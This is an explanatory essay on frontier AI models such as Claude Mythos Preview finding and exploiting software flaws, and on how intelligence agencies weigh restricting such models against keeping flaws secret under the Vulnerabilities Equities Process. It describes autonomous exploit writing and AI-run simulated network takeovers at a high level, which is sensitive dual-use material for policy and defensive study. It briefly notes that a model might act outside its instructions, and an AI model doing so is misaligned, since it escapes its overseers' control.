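# Why Security Agencies Want Frontier AI Restricted and Want Early Knowledge of the Flaws It Finds

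## Software flaws, AI models and the agencies concerned

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make software do something its owner did not intend. Criminals use vulnerabilities to steal data or shut down systems, and intelligence agencies use them to spy. For decades, finding a serious flaw in well-tested software took expertise that few people had. In 2026 the most capable AI models, called frontier models, began to find thousands of these flaws and write working attacks that exploit them. Who may use such a model and who hears first about the flaws it finds then became questions of national security, after having mostly concerned software companies.

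### The life of one flaw

In November 2008 the developers of FreeBSD, a free operating system used on servers, added code that helps a file server check who is sending it requests. A mistake in the code allowed an overlong message to overwrite neighbouring memory and give its sender control of the machine. Nobody reported the mistake for more than seventeen years.

Nicholas Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, found the FreeBSD vulnerability in March 2026 by having Claude search the code. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the procedure. The researchers put the software in a sealed environment with no internet connection and ask the model, in about a paragraph, to find a vulnerability. The model first ranks every file from 1 to 5 by how likely it is to contain one.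 Separate copies of the model then take a file each, starting with the likeliest. Each copy reads the code, guesses where it might fail, runs the program to test the guess, and writes a report if the guess is right. A final copy judges whether the reported flaw is real and worth attention. For FreeBSD, the researchers also asked for an exploit, a working method or program that uses a vulnerability to gain access or do damage. After several hours and several hundred files, the model produced one that gave full control of a server, with no human help after the first request.

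The flaw was now a zero-day, a vulnerability that the software's maker does not yet know of or has not yet had time to fix. Whoever holds a zero-day can use it, sell it or report it. A government can also retain it, keeping it secret for its own use instead of telling the maker. American agencies decide jointly whether to retain a flaw, through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. Anthropic chose coordinated disclosure, the usual practice among security researchers, in which the finder tells the maker privately and publishes only after a fix or an agreed deadline.

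FreeBSD responded quickly. Anthropic's public record of the flaw, *ANT-2026-MVVACQKN · freebsd/freebsd-src*, shows that the project acknowledged Carlini's report on 19 March, the day he sent it. He told the developers that he was "like 99% sure I'm right" but uneasy, because someone should have caught such an obvious mistake years earlier. *rpcsec_gss*, by the FreeBSD developer markj (2026), dates the fix to 24 March, and the project released it in the early hours of 26 March GMT. FreeBSD (2026) published an advisory that night, which credited Carlini "using Claude" and told users of every supported version to update and restart their machines.

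The accounts differ on who could take over the core of the system. FreeBSD wrote that the attacker had to be an authenticated user, someone whom the server already recognises. Carlini and colleagues say that anyone who could reach the server over the internet could do it. Anthropic's version is probably right, because the note that markj attached to the repair also describes an unauthenticated user taking control. Either way, only machines that had loaded one optional component were open to this attack.

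A fix protects a system only after it is installed. The patch window is the time between the discovery of a flaw and the installation of its fix on affected systems. The period after the fix is released can be the most dangerous, because the advisory and the fix show attackers where to look. Three days after FreeBSD announced a flaw, the security firm Calif asked Claude to write an exploit for it. According to Calif's *Claude Wrote a Full FreeBSD Remote Kernel RCE with Root Shell*, this took about eight hours in total. Claude worked for about four of those hours, and the person in charge was away for much of the rest.

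Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model built 8 working exploits from 18 recent security fixes for the Firefox browser. It also built 8 from 21 fixes to the core of Windows, whose source code is secret, and each of these gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) reports that, for Windows, the first demonstration took 31 minutes and the slowest full exploit took about 5.7 hours. Organisations seldom install fixes that quickly, because their technicians often have to test a fix first in case it crashes something, and many fixes require them to take systems offline. Axios notes that most attacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet patched.

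Finders try to allow for this delay. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* commits the company to normally wait 30 days after a fix before it publishes full technical details. The policy gives makers 90 days to fix flaws that Anthropic reports before the end of 2026. For later reports, the deadline falls to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest.

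A repair within a week is far from typical. By 2 November 2026, according to a running tally from Anthropic (2026), the company had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 open-source projects, whose code anyone may read, and knew of fixes for 629 of them, or about 12%. That share looks worse than it is because some of the reports were only days old. But other flaws were still waiting to be reported. Claude models had flagged 37,966 candidates in a year, and people have to check most of these before Anthropic passes them on. Someone else may also find a flaw that is waiting in a queue, which security researchers call rediscovery. VulnCheck, a firm that tracks vulnerabilities, gives the example of a flaw in OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library. The startup AISLE found it and supplied a fix well before Anthropic reported it.

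### What changed in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the general-purpose language model behind the FreeBSD discovery, on 7 April 2026. Carlini and colleagues say that they did not train it specifically to attack software, and that the skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unaided. If that is right, any developer who makes a model good enough at programming will also make it capable of attacking software, even without intending to.

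In a few weeks of testing, the model found thousands of flaws that Anthropic rates as high or critical in severity, including some in every major operating system and web browser. The oldest was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine remotely. The thousand runs over the OpenBSD code cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. Another flaw, 16 years old, was in a line of code in FFmpeg, a video library, that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem. It was not very dangerous, and Carlini and colleagues doubt that anyone could build a working exploit from it. To check the model's severity ratings, outside experts reviewed 198 of its reports by hand and gave the same rating in 89% of cases.

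The larger change was in exploits. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned flaws in Firefox into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview did so 181 times in a rerun of the experiment. In another test, on about a thousand open-source projects, it took complete control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 took control of none. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked it in the evening for a way to break into a system remotely and had a working exploit the next morning. After several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, the core of the system that most servers run, it could not remotely exploit any of the flaws it had found, but it chained two, three or four of them together so that someone with an ordinary account could take over the whole machine.

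Outsiders could check little of this at the time, since more than 99% of the flaws had no fix yet and Anthropic withheld the details. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran its own trials. Its report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes two kinds. In the first, a model has to break into a small target system and retrieve hidden text. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of the expert-level tasks, which no model could complete before April 2025. The second is a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI named "The Last Ones". It has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. It failed on a second network,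 "Cooling Tower", which imitates an industrial site.

A newer version of the same model soon overcame that second failure. In a retest reported in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, it finished the first network in 6 of 10 attempts and the industrial one in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the first in 3 of 10. These networks are easier to attack than many real ones because the attacker starts with a foothold inside, nobody is defending, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI concluded that the original version could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own, but AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

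Anthropic did not put the model on general sale. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access and up to $100 million in usage credits to Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and seven other launch partners, and to more than 40 further organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) argues that other developers would soon have models with similar skills, perhaps without the same care, and that the organisations whose software everyone depends on should have the chance to repair it first. General release would have to wait for better safeguards, meaning the training, filters and account checks that stop a model from helping with dangerous requests. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the model's skill at building complete attacks as a primary motive for the restriction.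 Anthropic also disclosed that it was in continuing talks with US officials about what the model could do in attack and defence.

Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the first partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws by June. The company was then adding about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care. It now described checking, reporting and fixing the flaws as the bottleneck. Anthropic and the US government also came to disagree about wider access.

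Some people in security thought Anthropic was exaggerating Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities. *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, reviews the public evidence and reaches a mixed conclusion, because finding a flaw and exploiting it are separate skills. On exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and found Mythos Preview roughly seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a margin of error from 3 to 13 months ahead. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead.

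It is less clear how much better Mythos Preview is than earlier models at finding flaws. Across 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws on public record exceeded the 2025 level by 142% in April and by 262% in May, but spending on the search also rose sharply, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. In curl, a data-transfer program that people and AI tools had already checked many times, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it beat earlier tools. AISLE claims that even small, freely available models can recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a whole program. Epoch AI thinks Mythos Preview's advantage in discovery lies mostly in raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are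 serious. That still saves a good deal of human labour, a shortage of which is delaying the reporting of flaws already found.

*Claude Mythos 5.2* is now Anthropic's most capable model for cybersecurity, and only vetted organisations can use it. OpenAI says that its GPT-6 Astra, given suitable tools and access, can find zero-days in many hardened systems and develop new attacks on them without human direction. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in October 2026 that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer, are six to seven months behind.

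### The agencies and their two interests

The US National Security Agency (NSA) intercepts foreign communications, often by breaking into foreign computers and phones, and protects the networks that carry American classified information. It can use software flaws to break in, but it also has a reason to want them repaired, since American officials and foreign governments run much of the same software.

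The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) does only defensive work. It helps protect the networks of civilian government departments and advises the companies that run services such as power and water. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests AI models, including for their ability to attack computers. It does not spy or run networks.

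Britain divides the work similarly. GCHQ, its communications intelligence agency, is the counterpart of the NSA and also handles both intelligence gathering and defence. Its defensive arm, the National Cyber Security Centre, deals openly with companies and the public. AISI, which tested Mythos Preview, is part of the government's science and technology department, not GCHQ, but publishes some of its advice jointly with the Centre.

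Both countries belong to the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance with Canada, Australia and New Zealand. In June 2026 the alliance's cyber security agencies jointly warned that AI was increasing "the speed, scale, and sophistication of cyber threats", as Risky Business' *Open Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* reported.

Security agencies want to limit access to AI models whose developers they do not trust to keep control of them. A customer could misuse a model, a thief could copy it, or the model could act outside its instructions. The agencies also want to learn about the software flaws that models find, before the software's makers have fixed them. An agency can use that early knowledge to protect government systems or to break into someone else's.

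Those two uses can conflict. Suppose the NSA had heard of the FreeBSD flaw on 19 March, the day Carlini reported it. Its staff who defend classified networks would have wanted the fix as soon as possible and, until then, the optional component switched off on every server they look after. Its staff who collect foreign intelligence might have wanted the flaw left open, because they could have broken into any foreign server with that component for a week, or for much longer if FreeBSD had never found out. The NSA and GCHQ each have both kinds of staff working under one director.

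## What early knowledge of a flaw is worth to an intelligence agency

The NSA could have used a week's notice of the FreeBSD flaw in several ways, only some of which involve attacking anyone. Agencies rarely disclose how they use a flaw that is about to be fixed.

### Uses of advance notice

One use of early knowledge is to protect the agency's own networks. Its staff could have switched off the optional FreeBSD component and searched stored network traffic for overlong messages that trigger the flaw. If they had found one, they would have learned that somebody else, perhaps a foreign spy service, already knew of the flaw and was using it.

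An intelligence agency that discovers an enemy's cyberweapon faces an awkward choice, which the security technologist Bruce Schneier described in *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities* (2014). Suppose the NSA learns by spying that China has built a weapon around a flaw but has not yet used it. If the NSA gets the flaw fixed, China may switch to another that the NSA doesn't know about, but keeping quiet leaves American computers open to the attack.

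Advance notice also warns an agency that one of its own secret tools is about to stop working, so it can finish urgent operations and find another way into the systems it is watching. Private exploit developers already respond to such warnings. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, describes a research group that published a few of its own secret flaws, in some cases because it realised others were about to find them.

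Even a few days' early knowledge of a flaw can be enough for spying. An attacker who gets into a machine with an exploit can install an implant, a separate program that keeps the access open. The exploit therefore has to work only once on each target, and repairing the flaw does not necessarily remove the implant. An agency with a week's notice could break into many servers and stay in some of them for months, even if it did not retain the flaw.

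Some targets remain vulnerable after a fix is released because their owners install it late. VulnCheck (2026) added 884 flaws to its list of those known to have been used in attacks during 2025, and more than half of them had identifiers from earlier years. Advance notice gives an agency the greatest edge before a flaw is announced. Its edge against late patchers is smaller than it used to be, because an exploit like Calif's takes only hours to build once the flaw is public.

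### A simple model of a secret flaw

Suppose a secret flaw gives an agency access worth v per year. The agency can lose it at any time, because the maker repairs it, someone else finds and reports it, or a target detects the attack. Let h be the combined rate of loss per year. If h is constant, the chance that the flaw still works after t years is e^(−ht), where e is about 2.718. Adding up the value over T years, and weighting each moment by that chance, gives an expected value of

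v(1 − e^(−hT))/h.

Over five years with h = 0.06, a loss of about 6% per year, this comes to 4.3v, so the agency can expect 4.3 years of use out of a possible five. With h = 1 it can expect only about one year, and 63% of flaws would be lost within twelve months and more than 99% within five years. Over ten years, the expected use rises to 7.5 years at the slower rate but stays at about one year at the faster rate.

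Keeping the flaw secret also puts the agency's own country at risk, because that country runs the same software. Let p be the chance that an adversary finds the flaw while the agency is keeping it secret, and D the harm the adversary would then do to the agency's country. On this account, secrecy is worthwhile only if the expected value of the access is greater than pD.

The answer can change sharply with h and p, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the access is worth $10 million per year, h is 0.06 and p is 10%, the agency expects to gain $43 million, and secrecy is worthwhile as long as the harm would be less than about $430 million. If h rises to 1 and p to 50%, the expected gain falls to $10 million, and secrecy is no longer worthwhile once the harm exceeds $20 million. Nobody can put such an exact dollar value on a stolen state secret, and the model leaves out the chance that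 someone steals the exploit from the agency. The model still shows why agencies care so much about whether other people will find the same flaw.

An adversary who finds the flaw and also keeps it secret increases p without increasing h. The agency's exploit keeps working, and the agency may wrongly believe that nobody else has one.

American officials call flaws with a very low p "nobody but us", or NOBUS, meaning that only the agency can find and use them. Schneier credits Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, with talking about flaws in these terms. Leaving such a flaw open is supposed to expose Americans to little danger, because no adversary can exploit it. Schneier accepted this as a general framework but wrote that many people in his field did not know how anyone could judge in practice whether a flaw was NOBUS.

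Schneier argued that the case for secrecy depends on how many flaws there are. If they are rare, two countries searching the same program will often find the same ones, and each repair makes everyone noticeably safer. If they are plentiful, China and the United States will mostly hold different flaws, and repairing one does little to stop the next attack. Schneier thought flaws were plentiful but some were much easier to find than others, so anyone who finds one should expect someone else to find it soon. His example was Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that went unnoticed for about two years until two teams found it within days of each other. He concluded that the government should fix almost all the flaws it finds.

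### How long flaws stay secret

Two studies published in 2017 tried to measure this and came to different answers.

Ablon and Bogart obtained records of 207 exploits, covering 2002 to 2016, from a private research group they call BUSBY. They thought the records fairly representative of what a sophisticated state might hold. They found that about 40% of the underlying flaws had become public by March 2016, while 38% were still unknown. The rest fit neither description. In 21 cases, for example, programmers had accidentally removed the flaw while rewriting the code, so it survived only in older versions.

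Ablon and Bogart estimated lifetimes using survival analysis, a method that medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. They applied it to 127 exploits with a known starting date and a clear fate. Half lasted at least 5.07 years, a quarter lasted no more than 1.51 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years. The average was 6.9 years, but Ablon and Bogart had to extrapolate because so many of the exploits still worked. To do this, they assumed a constant rate of loss, as the simple model does. An average life of 6.9 years implies that h is about 0.145.

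Another of their figures is lower. In the median one-year period, outsiders found and published about 5.7% of the flaws in the stockpile, which corresponds to an h of about 0.06. The results varied so much between periods that the standard deviation was larger than the median. Over the full 14 years, the overlap was 40%.

Ablon and Bogart also tested whether an agency could predict which flaws would last. They compared different types of flaw, operating systems, kinds of exploit, and open-source and closed-source software. None of these made a statistically significant difference, perhaps because the sample was small. If an agency cannot identify long-lived flaws in advance, it has little basis for declaring that nobody else will find a particular flaw.

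The other study, *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017), used software makers' records. It covered 2,679 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and counted how many had been reported by at least two separate parties. The share was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. For OpenSSL it was only 2 out of 57, but the project's records were poor and did not credit both of the teams that found Heartbleed.

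These figures come from the revised version of Herr and colleagues' paper. The first version gave higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because Google's automatic testing system had generated many of the duplicates in Chrome. It also suggested that rediscovery of flaws the US government kept secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. Herr and colleagues dropped that estimate in the revision and wrote that they could not make a strong claim about the flaws that intelligence agencies hold.

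The disagreement is widest for short periods. Ablon and Bogart's RAND study put the overlap after 90 days at less than 1%. Herr and colleagues rejected that figure as too low, having found 9.5% for Chrome and 20.2% for Android after three months. Much of the gap comes from differences in the kinds of flaws sampled. BUSBY's researchers chose flaws that they could turn into reliable exploits, while the software makers' records include any serious flaw that someone reported.

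For an intelligence agency, the RAND sample is probably the better guide, despite its size. But both studies miss anyone who finds a flaw and tells nobody, as a foreign spy service would. The makers' records also miss people who would have found a flaw after it was fixed, since they no longer had a reason to report it. The only direct evidence about NSA flaws is thin, and comes from a leak of the agency's tools, including the exploit EternalBlue, by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Herr and colleagues note that others had already discovered one of the five serious flaws in the leak.

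The table shows the model's results for these estimates, under the assumptions that any rediscovery ends the secret and that the rate of rediscovery is constant. Herr and colleagues, however, found that more than 60% of rediscoveries happened in the first month.

| Basis for the estimate | h per year | Chance of lasting five years | Expected use out of five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablon and Bogart, share found by others in a year | 0.06 | 74% | 4.3 years |
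| Herr and colleagues, Chrome | 0.11 | 56% | 3.8 years |
| Ablon and Bogart, average life of 6.9 years | 0.145 | 48% | 3.6 years |
| Herr and colleagues, Android | 0.25 | 29% | 2.9 years |
| Invented example of rapid loss | 1 | under 1% | 1.0 year |

On any of the measured rates, an agency in 2017 could expect a secret flaw to be useful for years.

### What buyers pay

Exploit prices give a rough idea of v. Brokers buy exploits from researchers and resell them, often to governments. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) reports that in 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised offers of $5 million to $7 million for an iPhone exploit, up to $5 million for Android and up to $3 million for Chrome. Actual sale prices are seldom public.

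Pesoli and colleagues stress that buyers pay for more than a flaw. The highest prices are for a chain of several flaws that works reliably from a distance, needs no click from the victim, escapes the phone's internal barriers and is hard to detect. Buyers also want exclusive access to it. An AI model that produces a thousand suspected flaws for a few dollars each has not produced such a chain, so finished exploits could stay expensive even if finding flaws becomes cheap.

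Prices in 2026 fit that argument. In *The Economics of Security Vulnerabilities*, Vlcek reports offers of up to $9 million for an exploit chain that takes over a modern smartphone without the user clicking anything. Vlcek writes for AISLE, which sells AI tools for finding flaws and so has an interest in showing that discovery is still valuable. ForkLog, a news site, attributes the increase in prices to competition from richer brokers and to faster updates from Apple and Google, which shorten the time an exploit works.

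Buyers who pay more for an exploit that lasts for less time must value each month of access more highly than before, or have fewer alternatives. In the model, a $7 million exploit costs about $2 million per year if the buyer expects 3.6 years of use, but $7 million per year if the buyer expects only one. Herr and colleagues predicted in 2017 that if rediscovery became more common, exploits would keep their value for less time but might cost more because they would be scarcer.

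Military planners face the same costs. *Quantifying Vulnerability Lifespans for U.S. Marine Corps Joint Cyber Weapons*, another RAND study, by Tierney, Wilson and colleagues, estimated that the Marines would need $125 million to $375 million over five years to keep at least five cyber weapons working, or roughly $5 million to $15 million per weapon per year. The range is wide because nobody knows how quickly the flaws will disappear. Minor updates, any of which might remove a flaw, arrive on average every 20 days for mobile phones and every 178 days for industrial control systems.

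### What AI has changed

All of the lifetime estimates date from before AI models could find serious flaws. Searching for flaws has since become much cheaper. Xint's *The falling cost of a hack* reports tests of publicly available models on a critical flaw in V8, the part of Chrome that runs the code in web pages. The flaw was not in the models' training data. The best model from eight months earlier had run for 25 hours, at a cost of $350, without finding it. A model available in July found it for $43, and in September another found it in 13 minutes for $4.24. This is a single flaw, chosen by a company that sells security testing, but other evidence points the same way.

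Finding and exploiting flaws also takes less skill than it used to. In *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before*, Greg Otto (2026), a reporter with no coding experience, describes how he used two free AI models to find a critical flaw in six hours. The flaw was in an add-on for the website software WordPress that more than 40,000 sites used. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026) covers tests of 50 models by the security firm Forescout. Half of them could write a working exploit unaided, whereas 93% of the models Forescout tried a year earlier had failed at writing exploits.

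Like anyone else who looks for flaws, an intelligence agency can use frontier AI to search more software for the same money and to replace a flaw sooner when it can no longer be used. If the agency needs a way into one kind of server, twelve flaws that each last a month are as useful as one that lasts a year, provided each is available before the last one stops working. A steady supply of new flaws then becomes more valuable than a large stockpile of old ones.

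But everyone else can search for flaws more easily too, and open-source maintainers now receive more reports and more duplicates. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle security reports for the Linux kernel. His team received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and five to ten a day by the spring of 2026, most of them correct. Tarreau said that different people were also reporting the same flaw daily, which had never happened before. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* quotes Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complaining in May of "enormous duplication due to different people finding the same things with the same tools".

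The kernel's developers have changed their rules in response. *Security bugs*, a page of the official Linux documentation, now tells anyone who finds a flaw with the help of AI to treat it as already public, because several researchers often find such flaws on the same day. Jacob Bachmeyer gave the same advice on a mailing list for open-source security. Clemens Lang (2026) of the software company Red Hat supported it in a reply, saying that colleagues were receiving duplicate reports from independent groups during the embargo, the short period when developers keep a flaw secret while they prepare a fix.

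Douglas Bagnall (2026), in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age*, comes closest to giving a rate. He works on Samba, a widely used file-sharing program, and estimates that "maybe a third" of its valid security bugs are reported more than once. He does not say over what period, and the period greatly affects the result. If a third of flaws are rediscovered within a year, the yearly rediscovery rate h is about 0.4, and an agency can expect 2.1 years of use from a secret flaw out of a possible five. If a third are rediscovered within three months, h is about 1.6 and the expected use falls to about seven months.

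These duplicates may make an agency's best secrets look more at risk than they are. They come from people using similar tools on popular open-source programs, and the flaws that everyone finds are the easy ones. Public models can still miss harder flaws. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) describes an April 2026 test of five models, two of them open-source, on two flaws that Mythos Preview had found. None of the five found either flaw without very revealing hints. Models have improved since then, and Xint's results suggest that a flaw can go from out of reach to trivial to find within months. An agency could test its own stockpile in a similar way, by giving each new public model the affected software and seeing which secret flaws it finds.

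### How many AI-found flaws attackers use

Most flaws have a v of nearly zero, because nobody finds it worthwhile to attack through them. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a VulnCheck report, Patrick Garrity (2026) checked 1,061 published flaws that people had found with the help of AI. By the middle of the year, attackers were known to have used 14 of them, or 1.3%, compared with about 1.4% of flaws in general. Anthropic had found 126 published flaws, and attackers had used one of them.

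Garrity concludes that the dangers of AI discovery have so far been overhyped. That fairly describes the first half of 2026, but his figures cannot settle the question. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) points out that Project Glasswing began only in April and similar programmes at Microsoft and OpenAI in May. Evidence of an attack often takes months to appear. His sample also includes only flaws that honest finders reported. It excludes any flaw that a criminal or spy service finds with AI and keeps secret, and a careful intelligence operation may never be detected.

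His figures on speed are mixed. The median time between publication of a flaw and the first known attack fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in the first half of 2026. Yet attackers used about 200 flaws within a month of publication, roughly the same number as in the two previous years. The share of exploited flaws that attackers were using on or before the day of publication fell from 29% to 23%.

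AI-found flaws may be more useful to attackers than this suggests. *Google: AI Is Changing the Pace and Profile of Vulnerability Discovery* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google's analysts found these flaws more likely to allow remote code execution, which lets an attacker run programs on a machine from a distance. Intelligence agencies value this kind of access, and they can benefit even if only a few flaws are usable. An agency that sees a thousand reports before the public does and can use 1% of them has ten flaws to exploit.

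### Why restricting a model can protect a secret

The mathematical model connects the agencies' two interests. If n separate groups are searching a program with a capable AI model, and each finds and reports a given flaw at a rate of r per year, the total rate of loss is h₀ + nr, where h₀ covers all other ways an agency can lose the flaw. If h₀ is 0.06 and r is 0.01, a hundred groups give a rate of 1.06, and the agency can expect 0.9 years of use out of five. With ten groups, the rate is 0.16 and it can expect 3.4 years. In this example, restricting the AI model to a tenth of its users more than triples the value of a flaw the agency already knows.

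Restriction can also create "nobody but us" flaws. If only one model can find a certain flaw, and only an agency and a few trusted companies can use that model, adversaries are unlikely to find the flaw. Keeping it secret stops being safe once a rival has an equally capable model.

Who uses the model matters more than how many use it. Criminals and foreign spy services raise p, the danger at home, and the agency's defenders and spies both gain from excluding them. Software makers raise h because they repair the flaws they find. Project Glasswing gave Mythos Preview to Apple, Google and Microsoft, whose products are among the most valuable targets for espionage. Under that kind of restriction, the makers could fix flaws an agency has kept secret sooner than if nobody had the model. The agency would then have a reason to seek early word of what the makers find, so that it could use a flaw before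 it is fixed or prepare to lose it.

None of this proves that an agency has supported restrictions to protect its stockpile of flaws. An agency that cared only about defence would also want to keep a powerful model away from attackers.

The benefit to the stockpile is also temporary. Epoch AI estimates that models anyone can download are six to seven months behind the best ones. Suppose restriction holds h at 0.06 for six months, and h then rises to 1 as similar models become widely available. The agency can then expect 1.45 years of use out of five, compared with one year without the restriction, so six months of restriction adds slightly less than six months of access.

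## How the United States decides whether to disclose or keep a flaw

The "equities" in the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) are the interests that different American agencies have in a flaw. The process is government policy, not law, and its current rules are in a charter that the White House published in November 2017.

### Where the process came from

US agencies have used software flaws to attack others since at least the 1990s, according to *The U.S. Government and Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, a history by Columbia University researcher Jason Healey. Healey writes that the NSA developed a strong internal review in the early 2000s. Until 2010, though, the agencies had no procedure for telling each other about flaws or for settling disputes between attackers and defenders. OODA Loop, a security news site, traces the change to a 2008 order by President George W. Bush that called for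 such a procedure. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the intelligence agencies, issued a formal policy in 2010.

At first the agencies did not follow it. In Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*, Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, recalls that only the NSA reviewed flaws between 2010 and 2013. It did so internally, without taking its decisions to the National Security Council, which coordinates security policy for the president.

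In December 2013, a review group that President Obama had appointed after Edward Snowden's leaks about NSA surveillance called for a stronger process. The group recommended that the government generally get zero-days patched quickly (Recommendation 30). It said agencies should be allowed to use one only rarely and briefly, for high-priority intelligence, and after a senior review involving all the relevant departments.

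In April 2014, Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known of the Heartbleed flaw for at least two years and had used it to spy. ODNI denied this and, to support its denial, revealed to the public that the government had a formal process "biased toward" disclosure. The Obama administration revived the process that year. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, obtained a redacted copy of the old rules through a lawsuit. Dark Reading (2017) reported that technology experts demanded more openness after the Shadow Brokers leaked NSA tools, and that the Trump administration responded with the 2017 charter.

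### How a flaw goes through the review

A flaw enters the process if it is newly discovered and not publicly known. The charter treats a flaw as publicly known if information about it is public or the software's maker is aware of it. It also defines a zero-day as exploitable, so a suspicion that some code is faulty does not qualify. The process also excludes badly configured equipment and products designed without any security.

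The agency that found the flaw sends a description to the executive secretariat, which the NSA runs, and recommends disclosing or retaining it. The secretariat has one business day to tell the other agencies. Any agency with an interest in the flaw then has five business days to agree or object. If one objects, experts from the agencies concerned have seven business days to look for a compromise. If they can't find one, the case goes to the Equities Review Board.

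The board meets monthly, or sooner if something is urgent. Its members come from the departments of Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Energy and Commerce, and from ODNI, the CIA and the White House budget office. The NSA, which is part of the Defense Department, sends both intelligence and cyber defense staff. CISA is part of Homeland Security, and CAISI is part of Commerce. The board tries to reach consensus and takes a majority vote if it can't. An agency that loses can appeal to senior officials through the National Security Council.

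The charter gives the board four groups of questions:

- **Defence.** How widely do people use the product? How likely are adversaries to learn of the flaw, and how much harm could they do? Would the maker produce a fix, and would users install it?
- **Intelligence, law enforcement and military operations.** How useful is the flaw against important targets? Could the agency get the same results in another way? Would disclosure expose its sources or methods?
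- **Business.** How would companies react if they learned that the government had known of the flaw?
- **Foreign relations.** How would allies and other countries react?

The charter gives no formula for combining the answers, but disclosure has priority unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw for lawful intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The board can also choose an option between full disclosure and full secrecy. It can advise certain organisations on how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, restrict how agencies use it, tell allied governments in secret, or inform the maker by "indirect means", which the charter does not explain.

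If the decision is to disclose, the agency that found the flaw should tell the maker within seven business days where possible. Including the time taken to decide, the maker might not hear about the flaw for 13 business days, even when nobody objects. By comparison, FreeBSD released a repair a week after Carlini's report. If the decision is to keep the flaw secret, the board reconsiders every year until it decides to disclose, or until the flaw becomes known or stops working. Evidence that criminals or a foreign state are using the flaw triggers an emergency review, which members must decide within one business day.

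The charter exempts flaws covered by "partner agreements and sensitive operations" from the board's review and describes the exact categories in a classified annex. According to Zero Day, an agency that buys an exploit under a non-disclosure agreement does not have to submit the flaw for review. Sellers ask for such agreements when they want to sell the same exploit to other customers, so the exemption covers flaws that several buyers may already hold. Flaws received from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding are also exempt. Agencies must still report exempt flaws to the board's chair and the number of them to all members. A separate exemption covers flaws that security researchers or incident responders intend to disclose rapidly, so that review does not delay a repair.

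### Published figures and the position in 2026

The government has published very few numbers. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. It said makers had fixed some of the rest before it could notify them, and it had kept others secret for national security reasons. Officials have since repeated a figure of more than 90% for the VEP as a whole. None of these statements included the total number of flaws.

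Healey estimated from interviews, public documents and budgets that the NSA had a stockpile of dozens of flaws. When he asked an audience at the hacker conference Defcon to guess the number, most people guessed hundreds and some guessed thousands (Fortune, 2016).

The only annual count made public so far is in a one-page document, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. The agencies disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new submissions and 10 were cases from earlier years that the board had reconsidered. The number of flaws they kept is secret. The law also requires a public count of how many disclosed flaws the makers are known to have fixed, but the office wrote that the intelligence agencies do not collect that information.

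Those numbers are hard to reconcile with a simple reading of the 90% claim. In 2023, the agencies disclosed ten flaws they had previously kept. Unless the stockpile shrank that year, they must also have kept at least ten new flaws, which means they initially disclosed at most 29 of 39 new flaws, or 74%. The 90% claim could still be true if officials count flaws that they disclose after years of use, or if 2023 was an unusual year.

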